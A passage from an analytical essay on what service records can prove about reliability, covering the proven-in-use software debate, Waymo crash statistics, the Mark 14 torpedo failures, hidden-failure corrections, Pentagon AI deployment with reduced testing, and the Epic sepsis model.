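Peter Ladkin, a specialist in software safety, defends the statistics but is strict about when they apply. He and Littlewood report that many developers simply want to "put in the numbers" from their service logs and claim a safety level. They say this generally won't work, because the formula is valid only if:

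- each run is independent of the others and has the same chance of failure;
- somebody has detected every failure;
- the software will meet exactly the same mix of inputs in its new use as in the old one.

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure. The table requires only 30 million, but Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how anyone could show that the new use would have the same mix of runs as the logged use. This is because a run of an operating system lasts from start-up to shutdown and includes every input in that time, with its timing, and such a long sequence almost never occurs twice.

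Small differences between the old use and the new one can matter. Some software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into a maintenance mode. That combination may never appear in the old records but occur now and then in the new use. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working.

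Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, doubts the whole approach. In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (Leveson, 2013), a mailing-list exchange with Ladkin, she pointed out that a program can run millions of times without every part of it running that often. Code for handling rare errors may never run at all. Her example was Ariane 5, a European rocket that reused software from Ariane 4, including error-handling code that had hardly ever run in flight. Ladkin answered that Ariane 5 broke the rule about identical inputs, so it did not disprove the method. Leveson was unconvinced, saying she knew of many counter-examples and of no studies showing that the method worked in practice.

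Dewi Daniels and Nick Tudor object that software does not fail at random. It does not wear out, and a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time those exact circumstances return. They imagine a program that can't handle 29 February and starts running on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020, it will have run for 35,040 hours without a failure. The formula puts its failure rate below about 1 in 11,700 hours, which implies at most a 0.2% chance of failure the next day, even though the program is certain to fail that day.

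Their other example is a program whose counter cannot go above 65,535. It works 65,535 times and then fails on the next run.

Ladkin and Littlewood agree that a fault does not change and that the same circumstances always trigger it, but they answer that nobody knows when those circumstances will arise. If an urn holds 9,999 white balls and one black one, nothing about the balls is random, but someone who draws one without looking has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the black one. In the same way, a program's failure probability is the chance that its next input triggers a fault. The mix of inputs is so important because changing it can change that probability, just as changing the balls in the urn can change the chance of drawing a black one.

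The answer depends on inputs arriving at random, and in the leap-year example they do not. Dates come in a fixed order, and the software had not yet run on the date that mattered. Littlewood and Strigini call this a textbook mistake, because a proper test would sample from all the dates on which the software will run. They see it as a misuse of the method rather than a flaw in it.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, treats the counter similarly. The assessor must first define a trial with a known starting state and a clear success or failure at the end. If the counter keeps its value from one run to the next, the runs are not independent and the formula does not apply. His example of a qualifying system is a simplified reactor shutdown device, which receives one signal, gives one command, and resets all its memory before the next use.

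The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Daniels and Tudor accept that the statistics might suit a simple safety interlock with no memory. Ladkin agrees with them that nobody should just look up a number in the standard's table. They disagree mainly about what to do with complicated software.

Daniels and Tudor prefer to rely on a good development process. They say that in nearly 30 years no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software written to the aviation industry's standard failed to meet its requirements. They also recommend mathematical proof of software. Tudor has a financial interest in this recommendation because his company, D-RisQ, sells a tool for such proofs.

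Littlewood and Strigini reply that citing 30 years without such a loss is itself a statistical argument from a service record, though a vague one. To make it properly, someone would have to show that most of these systems reached the required reliability, and that they did so because they followed the standard.

The urn argument refutes the claim that probability has no place in judging software. But Leveson is right that a method needs testing in practice. A good test would compare the bounds from many service records with the failure rates that followed. Advocates of good practice also lack this kind of evidence. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property of software turned out to be false.

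The strict conditions do not hold for most complex software, but the formula still shows an outsider the most that a record could prove under ideal conditions. If a company cites 10,000 trouble-free hours as proof of less than one failure in a million hours, the outsider can reject the argument without taking sides, because even under ideal conditions a record of that length supports a claim of only about one failure in 3,300 hours.

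### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are an example of a system whose service record provides substantial evidence of reliability. The hardest claim to support is that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. In the United States there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, the figure Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used in a 2016 study. By the zero-failure formula, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate since 2014 at between 1.1 and 1.4, which lowers the requirement to between 214 and 272 million miles.

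Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, has just reached that scale. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the national rate, human driving would have led to three or four deaths over that distance. Waymo's record would be barely convincing with no deaths and unconvincing with one or two. The company says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, which it does not report separately.

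Less severe crashes are much more common, so it takes less driving to measure their rate. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on similar roads in the same areas and counts every crash, regardless of fault. Its percentages imply that its cars had about 183 crashes with a reported injury, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. They also imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had 58.

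Three crashes is a small number, so the true rate could be higher than the observed one. At 95% confidence, three crashes are consistent with an average of up to 7.8 over the same distance. Even at that average, Waymo's cars would have 87% fewer of these crashes than human drivers.

The comparison has held up as the mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a peer-reviewed study at 7.1 million miles by Kusano and colleagues, who found 80% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's update at 170 million miles and the analysis that Waymo (2026) published in June give later figures:

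| Miles without a human driver | Reduction in crashes with any injury | Reduction in crashes with serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 80% | not reported |
| 170 million | 82% | 92% |
| 220 million | 82% | 94% |
| 271.3 million | 82% | 95% |

Each row includes the miles in the rows above it, so the figures would be similar even if recent performance had changed somewhat. Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The reductions were almost as large relative to people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

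Waymo has an interest in these results, but outsiders can check much of the work. A federal order requires the company to report its crashes, and it publishes the data behind its figures. This record also avoids several weaknesses of the "proven in use" cases. Waymo knows how far its cars have driven, their sensors detect even minor contacts, and their record can be compared with that of human drivers on the same streets. The argument does not depend on there being no failures, so one more crash would hardly change it.

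Waymo's results vary widely around the averages. Its reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles. Its cars have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow, so it is good evidence about the streets where Waymo already operates but weaker evidence about a new city or climate.

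The figures also combine many versions of the software, although strictly the statistics apply only to a single unchanged version. How much this matters depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week. Human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars usually have about three. If every car switched to a new version on the same day, one normal week would be enough to show that the new version was still better than human drivers at avoiding injury crashes.

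To support a reliability claim about crashes with a serious injury or a death, Waymo would need nearly four weeks without one. For deaths alone, it would need more than a year, and by then it would probably have changed the software again.

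## When a clean service record misleads

A confidence bound on the failure rate is calculated from the number of uses and the number of recorded failures. The bound will be wrong if some failures went unrecorded, if the system now works in different conditions, or if the product has changed. Collecting more of the same data does not correct these errors. A company with ten times as many trouble-free uses would report a bound ten times lower, but that bound could be just as wrong.

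### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the newest American submarine torpedo when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for it, and the bureau's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, both developed and tested it. It had three serious faults. It ran about ten feet too deep, its magnetic exploder often went off early, and its contact exploder often failed when the torpedo hit a ship. The Navy took until the autumn of 1943 to correct all three.

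A torpedo cost about $10,000, and the Navy was reluctant to destroy any in tests. Cox (2017), the director of the Navy's historical office, says in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that the Navy never tested a production torpedo against an actual target before the war. The magnetic exploder, which was supposed to go off beneath a ship's unarmoured bottom, had two live trials in 1926, which provided almost no evidence that it was reliable. According to *A New Perspective* in The Submarine Review, one shot sank an old submarine and the other passed underneath without exploding.

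In later trials the Navy replaced the warhead with an exercise head that brought the torpedo back to the surface. It also set torpedoes to pass under the target ship so that neither would be damaged. Testers counted any pass underneath as a success, including one by a torpedo running ten feet too deep.

Newport measured the torpedo's depth with a recorder in the exercise head. Both the recorder and the torpedo's own depth control relied on the water pressure at the torpedo's skin. F. J. Milford explains in a history for the Naval Submarine League that water flowing past a moving torpedo lowered the pressure at both sensors by almost the same amount. The depth control therefore steered the torpedo deeper until the pressure matched the setting, and the recorder then showed the depth the crew had set. Checking the recorder in still water could not expose the error, which arose only when the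 torpedo was moving.

The recorder would have shown ten feet whether the torpedo was running at ten feet or at twenty. Its readings therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, and a thousand of them provided no more evidence than one. The exercises also failed to reveal another cause of deep running, the weight of the live warheads. The exercise heads were lighter, and the bureau kept adding explosive to the live ones.

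There were warnings. Newport sometimes fired torpedoes through nets, where the holes showed the depth directly. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the bureau's official wartime history, reports that when the net and recorder readings differed, the testers discounted the nets because nets sag and drift. In 1938, during a destroyer exercise off California, many torpedoes came up covered in mud from the bottom, 90 feet down. The bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance or rough handling.

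The Navy probably fired more live torpedoes at enemy ships in December 1941 than it had fired for any purpose in all the years before. On 24 December the submarine *Sargo* fired 12 at four ships and hit nothing. The Bureau of Ordnance at first blamed the captains, and the Navy removed some of them from command. Tests at the Newport torpedo station had suggested in October 1941 that the torpedo ran four feet too deep, but the bureau did not tell the submarine commands until the following spring.

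In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken command of submarines in the Southwest Pacific, ordered his own test of their torpedoes. On 20 June his men began firing them at a fishing net in a bay at Albany, Australia, and found that they ran about 11 feet too deep. By then American submarines in the Pacific had fired over 800 torpedoes, about a year's production. The Bureau of Ordnance disputed the method and did not confirm an error of ten feet until 1 August, after the head of the Navy intervened.

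A few shots at a net were more informative than 800 shots in combat because a miss in combat has many possible explanations. The captain may have misjudged the target's speed, or the target may have turned. A hole in a net at the wrong depth is much harder to attribute to such causes.

### How each fault hid the next

Correcting the torpedoes' depth exposed the fault in the magnetic exploder. While torpedoes ran far below their targets, nobody could expect the exploder to work, so its failures attracted little attention. Sometimes the faults even cancelled out, when a torpedo aimed at a ship's side ran underneath it and the magnetic exploder damaged the ship anyway.

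At the correct depth, the torpedo entered the ship's magnetic field some distance from the hull, and the exploder could go off as much as 50 feet too soon. Through a periscope, an early explosion might look like a hit. Submariners believed that about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the bureau, working from combat reports, put the figure at no more than 2%. On 9 April 1943 the submarine *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers. Cox reports that seven would have hit if they had not exploded early.

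Lockwood, who by now commanded the submarines of the Pacific Fleet, had better evidence in decoded Japanese radio messages, which described premature explosions and did not depend on what an American captain thought he had seen. On 24 June 1943, at Lockwood's request, Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered the fleet to disable the magnetic exploders.

That left the contact exploder, which had worked well in torpedoes travelling at 33.5 knots. The Mark 14 ran at 46 knots, which nearly doubled the force of a square hit, and the shock could stop the firing pin from working. A glancing hit was gentler, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail.

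The service record gave almost no sign of this. In mid-1943 a report from Lockwood's command listed more than 1,800 torpedoes fired, over 600 hits, and only nine contact exploder failures. The bureau's history concedes that such reports "did not jibe with the truth". A torpedo that strikes a ship without exploding is easy to record as a miss.

On 24 July the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker. Its crew claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvoes exploded, and the captain took his last torpedo home for inspection. Lockwood's staff then fired torpedoes at an underwater cliff in Hawaii and dropped ten dummy warheads with real exploders onto a steel plate from 90 feet. Seven of the ten failed, according to a shorter Naval Submarine League article. Even with so few drops, this result implies at 95% confidence that the probability of failure in a square hit was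 at least 39%. The patrol reports implied that about 1.5% of all hits failed. Some of those hits were glancing, but that could hardly explain the whole difference.

A lighter firing pin solved the problem. The submarine *Barb* left Pearl Harbor on 30 September 1943 with 20 torpedoes that had been modified, and by mid-October every submarine leaving on patrol carried the modified torpedoes. The Mark 14 then became reliable and stayed in service until 1980.

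The bureau could reasonably suspect human error, because the reports it received were contradictory. Some captains claimed hits with more than 60% of their torpedoes and others with less than 10%, using the same equipment in the same waters. The German navy's torpedoes also had almost the same three faults. Japan tested its torpedoes extensively with live warheads against real ships, and they were reliable.

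### Correcting for failures that nobody records

If an assessor can estimate how many failures go unrecorded, the correction is simple. Let *p* be the failure probability and *d* the chance that a failure gets into the record. Each use then produces a recorded failure with probability *pd*, so *pd* replaces *p* in the zero-failure formula, and the 95% bound becomes:

*p* ≈ 3/(*nd*)

If people report every failure, 1,000 uses with no reported failures support an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. If they report only 20% of failures, the bound rises to 1.5%, and if they report 5%, it rises to 6%. If nobody would record a failure, the record sets no bound.

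The value of *d* has to apply to the kind of failure that matters. If a company catches every failure of nine equally common kinds and none of a tenth, its overall reporting rate is 90%, but its record contains no information about the tenth kind. At Newport, *d* was close to zero for errors in depth, although the testers would have noticed a torpedo that sank or failed to start.

An assessor can estimate *d* by planting known failures and counting how many get into the record. If the staff catch 16 out of 20, the best estimate is 80%, but at 95% confidence the true figure could be as low as 60%, and a cautious assessor would use the lower figure. The planted failures must resemble real ones. A second way of detecting failures also helps, if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. A second pressure recorder in the same place as Newport's first one would have given the same readings,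 so it would not have helped.

The number of uses, *n*, should include only uses in which the fault could have appeared. The Mark 10, an older submarine torpedo, entered service in 1915, but the bureau did not tell the fleet until January 1942 that it ran four feet too deep. Those 26 years included very few shots with live warheads. 500 nuclear warheads stored for 30 years accumulate 15,000 warhead-years, but *n* is still zero for faults that appear only when a warhead goes off. Storage does count as exposure for faults such as corrosion, as long as somebody opens the weapons and inspects them.

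### Crash and disengagement reports

Reports about automated cars raise similar problems, although there is far more data. Companies testing such cars in California have had to report their mileage and their disengagements, when the automated system stops driving or the test driver takes over. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, also has a standing order requiring companies across the United States to report certain crashes. Journalists and investors may be tempted to rank the companies using either set of reports.

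*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither California's disengagement reports nor the federal crash reports are enough on their own to rank self-driving car companies. Each company chooses its own routes, vehicles and testing strategy. A cautious company that tells its drivers to take over early will report more disengagements than a reckless one. California's reports have also left out tests on private roads and in other states, and the state has since changed its rules, so figures from different periods may not be comparable. The federal crash reports may be incomplete or unverified, and several can describe the same crash. They also don't include the number of miles driven, so a company that drives more will tend to report more crashes even if its cars are safer.

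Lin and colleagues identify four mismatches between data of this kind and the claims people base on them:

- **Construct:** the event that people count is not the ability they want to judge.
- **Exposure:** nobody has defined how many opportunities for failure there were.
- **Domain:** the data come from different conditions than those in the claim.
- **Capture and governance:** the results depend on who records the events, who defines them and who controls the data.

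As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. The evaluator starts with the claim rather than the available data, and works out what evidence the claim needs. The contract has five parts because it deals with capture and governance separately. It was designed for comparisons between AI systems, but it also works as a checklist for a single product. The table applies it to the torpedo report of mid-1943.

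| Part of the contract | What the evaluator must state | Problem in the torpedo report |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The ability in question, and why the measured outcome represents it | Reported failures are not the same as actual failures |
| Exposure | The number of opportunities for failure | The report counted 1,800 shots, but only torpedoes that struck a ship put the contact exploder to the test |
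| Domain | The conditions that the claim covers | One total covered hits at every angle, although square hits failed most often |
| Capture | How people observe and classify events | Captains had to tell a dud from a miss, often at night |
| Governance | Who controls the data and the comparison, and how independent they are | The bureau responsible for the exploder also judged the complaints about it |

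The contract is a proposal, and Lin and colleagues have not tested whether it improves anyone's judgement. It also relies on people knowing how their instruments can go wrong. Newport could have documented its depth recorder in full and still believed it was accurate.

Independent evaluation is hard because the company that operates a system usually has the best data about it and also an interest in the result. Waymo could compare its crash rate with that of human drivers because it knew its own mileage. Lin and colleagues would not exclude such companies from evaluations. They recommend that companies be open about their data and methods, that outsiders audit the work, and that independent researchers repeat the analysis where possible.

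### Records that omit the kind of failure

A record can mislead even when it includes every failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a driverless car that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. A detailed log records the number of failures and the kind of each, while a coarse log records only the number.

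In Salako and Muhammad's example, the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the monitor fails on no more than about one decision in nine billion, and assumes that each kind of failure has a probability of at least one in a thousand trillion (10⁻¹⁵). As in their earlier work, they calculate the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with these beliefs would give.

The coarse and detailed logs lead to the same confidence as long as there are no failures. But if the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor seems to need about 10 billion more correct decisions to get back to 95% confidence with the coarse log, and about 10 trillion with the detailed log. At ten decisions a second, that would take about 32 years of driving with the coarse log and about 32,000 years with the detailed log.

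A monitor can fail by allowing something dangerous or by intervening needlessly, and a good monitor might be far less likely to make one of these errors than the other. If a good monitor would almost never allow something dangerous, a single failure of that kind is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. The coarse log doesn't show which error occurred, so the assessor can't see this evidence. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would never make one of the two errors, a single failure can make 95% confidence impossible to regain, however many successes follow.

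When the log does not record which kinds of failure occurred, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of kinds and using the lowest result. Their numbers are illustrations and cannot be converted into crash rates. The calculation also assumes that somebody has classified each decision correctly, which can be difficult. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Analysts have to estimate what would have happened without the braking, and they may be wrong.

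### A record applies only to similar conditions

How often a system fails depends on its mix of inputs. Suppose software fails on 1 in 100,000 ordinary inputs and on 1 in 100 unusual ones. If 1% of inputs are unusual, it fails about once in 9,100 uses. If half of a new customer's inputs are unusual, the same code fails about once in 200 uses.

Two of the torpedo's faults had a similar cause: its exploders had worked well in conditions that differed from those in combat. The contact exploder had done well at a lower speed. Newport did most of its tests of the magnetic exploder in one magnetic latitude, where the earth's field is steep and the device worked best, but many of the submarines fought near the equator, where the field is flatter.

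Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, invents an example to show how harmless such a change can look. A company sells an industrial temperature sensor, and a hundred of these sensors have run the current software for a total of just over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. The zero-failure formula suggests a rate of no more than one dangerous failure in about 170,000 hours. A new customer's plant gets extremely hot for a few hours every day. The sensor's specification allows for such heat, and the old plants sometimes reached it too.

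The sensor also has some new supporting chips, which the company has checked thoroughly. In extreme heat they send error signals more often, sometimes four at once. The software can handle two such bursts, but on the third it runs out of memory and stops. This never happened in the old plants, because operators shut the plant down after any extreme heat and the software restarted. In the new plant the sensor fails about every two weeks, some 500 times as often as the record seemed to allow. An assessor had judged the new conditions "sufficiently similar", which is all that the safety standard IEC 61508 required.

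Peter Bishop, a software reliability researcher, worked out a way to adjust a failure-rate bound for a new mix of uses. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, bases the adjustment on how often each section of a program runs in the old use and in the new one. A simplified example shows why this matters:

1. A program has run for 30,000 hours without a failure, so its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 hours at 95% confidence.
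2. One section of it handles a rare event and has run only once every 1,000 hours, or 30 times in all.
3. Thirty clean runs allow that section a failure probability of about 10% per run.
4. In the new use, the event occurs every hour. That section alone could now cause a failure every ten hours, which is 1,000 times the original bound.

Testers can guard against this by running every section often, including those that the current use rarely needs. If the rare section had also run 30,000 times without a failure, its failure probability would be below 1 in 10,000 per run, and even hourly use would not raise the bound much. Bishop calls such coverage "fair", and said in the 2013 mailing-list exchange between Leveson and Ladkin that it can make the failure rate relatively insensitive even to drastic changes of use. He added that ordinary service does not provide fair coverage, but that service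 in several different environments comes closer. So 10,000 hours spread over ten different kinds of customer are better evidence for an eleventh kind than 10,000 hours with one.

Few outsiders can use the full method, because it requires counts of how often each section of the program has run. It also suits neural networks poorly, because they typically run much the same code on every input. In that case an assessor has to compare the inputs, asking which kinds will be more common in the new use and how often the old record included them.

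### When the product has changed

A product can change while its name stays the same. The production versions of the W68 and W84, two of the warheads in the 1987 Livermore report, had lower yields than their designers had predicted. Neither was a dud, but nobody ever found the reason for the shortfall. If the designers could not explain it even after a test, an outsider has little reason to trust an assurance that a new version is "essentially the same" as the old one.

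Discarding the old record after every change would be safe but wasteful, since a company that updates its software monthly would never have more than a month's record. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) treats reusing an old record as part of a wider problem, in which the evidence for one system comes from a related system or environment. An assessor can keep more of the old evidence the surer they are that the change did no harm.

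If the new version is certainly no worse than the old one, each clean use of the old version counts as much as a clean use of the new one. If the new version's failure probability is *p*, the old version's was at least *p*, so the chance of *n* clean uses of the old version and *m* of the new one is at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is then about 3/(*n* + *m*).

Certainty of that kind is rare. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) study what a driverless car's safe operation before a change can prove about its safety afterwards, given evidence that the change was an improvement. To illustrate partial confidence with invented numbers, suppose a long record has established that the old version fails on 1 in 10,000 uses. The assessor is 90% sure that an update left this rate unchanged, but fears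 that it raised the rate to 1 in 1,000.

Before anyone uses the new version, the assessor is 90% confident in it, and no further evidence about the old version can raise that figure. By Bayes' rule, about 830 clean uses of the new version would raise it to 95%. An assessor who ignored the old record and began at 50% would need about 3,300 clean uses to reach 95%. The old record therefore reduces the new evidence needed by about three-quarters, but only if the 90% is justified.

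Old evidence can also help if the earlier version may have had no faults. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) examine this case in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*. Suppose there was an even chance that the old version had no faults, and that otherwise it would have failed on average once in 1,000 uses. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the chance that it had no faults is 95%. If the assessor is 98% sure that the change introduced no faults, there is about a 93% chance that the new version has none, even before anyone has used it. This reasoning works best for simple software.

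These calculations require good reason to believe that a change did no harm. One reason could be that the change affected a separate part of the product. In Ladkin's example, the company rewrites the faulty code that stores the sensor's error messages and leaves the code that measures temperature alone. It then has to show that the two parts do not interfere. A developer who retrains an AI model usually cannot confine the change to a separate part.

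Ladkin does not let the company count its old hours even after this careful repair, because the old version had failed in the new conditions. The company builds up another half a million clean hours with the new version. That is enough for SIL 1, the lowest safety level, but its next customer needs SIL 2, which takes three million, so the company refuses the order. The customer buys from a competitor that keeps poorer records but has done the paperwork the standard requires. The story is invented, but the incentive is realistic. A company that looks harder for failures will find more of them, and buyers who compare only the number of recorded failures will favor its less careful competitors.

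A developer's past updates are also evidence about the next one. An assessor would need to see 29 harmless updates in a row to be 95% confident, from that history alone, that an update has no more than a 10% chance of making the product worse. Someone would also have had to watch each update closely enough to notice any harm.

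## Judging AI systems deployed with little evaluation

AI companies replace their models every few months, and the Pentagon wants to be able to deploy the latest ones within 30 days of public release. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, set this target in an AI strategy memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth on 9 January. Hegseth told the department's AI office to arrange deliveries from suppliers to meet the target, and he made it a "primary procurement criterion". He also named testing and certification among the areas in which the department must remove "blockers", and set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law.

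The memo requires the department to be able to deploy a new model within 30 days. It does not order the department to deploy every new model, or forbid testing in the meantime. According to War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, a presidential memorandum in June went further and mandated deployment within a month.

### What a deadline does to the evidence

A deadline limits how many unsuitable models testers can stop. Suppose testers with enough time would catch 70% of unsuitable models, and the department deploys everything else. It then deploys all the suitable models and 30% of the unsuitable ones, so the likelihood ratio for deployment is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If only one evaluation in five finishes within 30 days and the department deploys the other models anyway, testers stop only 14% of unsuitable models, and the ratio falls to 1/0.86, or about 1.2.

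An outsider who started at 50% would move to 77% in the first case and 54% in the second. These figures are invented, but a deadline that falls before the evaluation can finish will push the ratio towards 1 unless the department holds back the models it has not finished testing.

Hegseth argued in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He expects a long race in military AI, does not want troops to work with models that are months or years old, and wants feedback from users "within days not years". Speaking of weapons buying in general, he said in a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk".

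This argument is partly persuasive. New models are often more capable, so a year of evaluation can leave soldiers with a worse tool. Users in the field also find faults that a laboratory would miss, but they can report only the faults they notice. As with the missile defence of 2004, outsiders can learn little about a system's reliability from a decision to deploy it that puts speed first.

### Targets processed and targets checked

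The Pentagon memo calls for measures of "deployment velocity", cycle time, usage and "mission impact" once a model is in service. Only mission impact could show whether the model gets things right, and only if someone checks outcomes. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, made a typical claim of success when he said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 (Fortune, 2026), but the time saved doesn't measure the draft's accuracy.

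War on the Rocks reports that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's model, inside a targeting system called Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, a campaign of 13,000 strikes over 38 days. Project Maven has since put its capacity at 5,000 targets in a day. Both figures measure output. A program that picked points on a map at random could also produce 5,000 targets a day, so that figure is almost no evidence that the targets are correct.

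Throughput determines how many mistakes a given error rate causes. If 95% of 5,000 targets a day were correct, 250 a day would be wrong. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour, which is one every 3.6 seconds. Ten people sharing the work would have 36 seconds for each decision.

The latest public accuracy figures date from 2024, when Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. They cover only one part of the job and predate the campaign, so they don't give the error rate of the 2026 targets. Nobody outside the programme knows whether Maven has improved. Checking a random sample of past targets would reveal far more about its reliability than another 5,000 unchecked targets. If investigators established what had really been at each of 300 randomly chosen targets and found every one correct, the error rate for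 that period would be below 1% at 95% confidence.

### Fewer testers and fewer public reports

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, is the obvious organisation to make such checks, but Hegseth cut it sharply in May 2025. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there that slowed the delivery of weapons, and his order projected savings of $300 million a year. According to GAO's June 2026 audit, authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the civilian staff before the order at 82, so the office lost fewer people than posts.

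The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Its remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

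Fast-track programmes have the least oversight. As of February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 programmes in the "middle tier of acquisition", a route for fielding new equipment quickly. Staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid tests that the law otherwise requires.

GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls. It did not find a weapon that had done so, and could hardly have, because its auditors were examining the test office rather than the weapons. But the finding does affect how much an outsider can infer when no fault becomes known. Suppose the office would report 80% of the serious faults in programmes it oversees. If it oversaw every fast-track programme, a lack of bad news would be five times as likely for a sound system as for a faulty one. Since it oversees 15 in 110, it would report only about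 11% of the faulty systems, and a lack of bad news would be only 1.12 times as likely for a sound system as for a faulty one.

Outsiders may not learn of poor test results. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to POGO, which has put copies on its own site. The Pentagon called this a security measure. According to the OECD's *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks* (2026), it said adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. An official told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had moved to a restricted network, but on 17 August anyone who knew the address could still open them on the public site.

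The worry is reasonable because AI makes it easier to combine scattered facts. But the law requires an unclassified annual report, as Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross noted in an August letter asking Hegseth to restore the removed reports (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The removal isn't evidence against any particular weapon, because it covered reports on good and bad weapons alike. If future reports also stay hidden, outsiders will have to rely on base rates that grow older each year.

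In October GAO published a survey of ten of the more than 300 military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that six of the ten officials who replied said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

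The six project teams that reported risks should worry us least, because any careful team will find some and the other four may not have looked. The uncertainty about monitoring is worse, because if nobody looks for failures, a system's service record puts no limit on how high its failure rate could be. However, the sample is small, GAO selected the projects, and some were at an early stage. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* also notes that a majority had at least begun to apply the tenets. The Pentagon agreed to GAO's two recommendations, one of which was to address staffing in its responsible-AI division. Military Times reports that three of the division's ten posts were filled in February.

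### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released an AI model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of developing it. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model after little testing, and outsiders eventually measured how well it worked.

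The usual measure of such a model is its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic developed its model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUC of 0.63. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study from Houston, cites earlier research in which the standard alerts caught 33% of cases and were right 12% of the time.

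Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would have reduced the false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is true, but the model would also have caught fewer cases, and the threshold can't explain an AUC of 0.63 because AUC covers every possible threshold. The definition of sepsis explains more, since Epic had identified cases from billing codes while the researchers used clinical signs. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but thought its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could get credit for predicting sepsis that a doctor had already begun to treat.

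The Michigan result holds beyond one hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and found a similar figure, 0.65.

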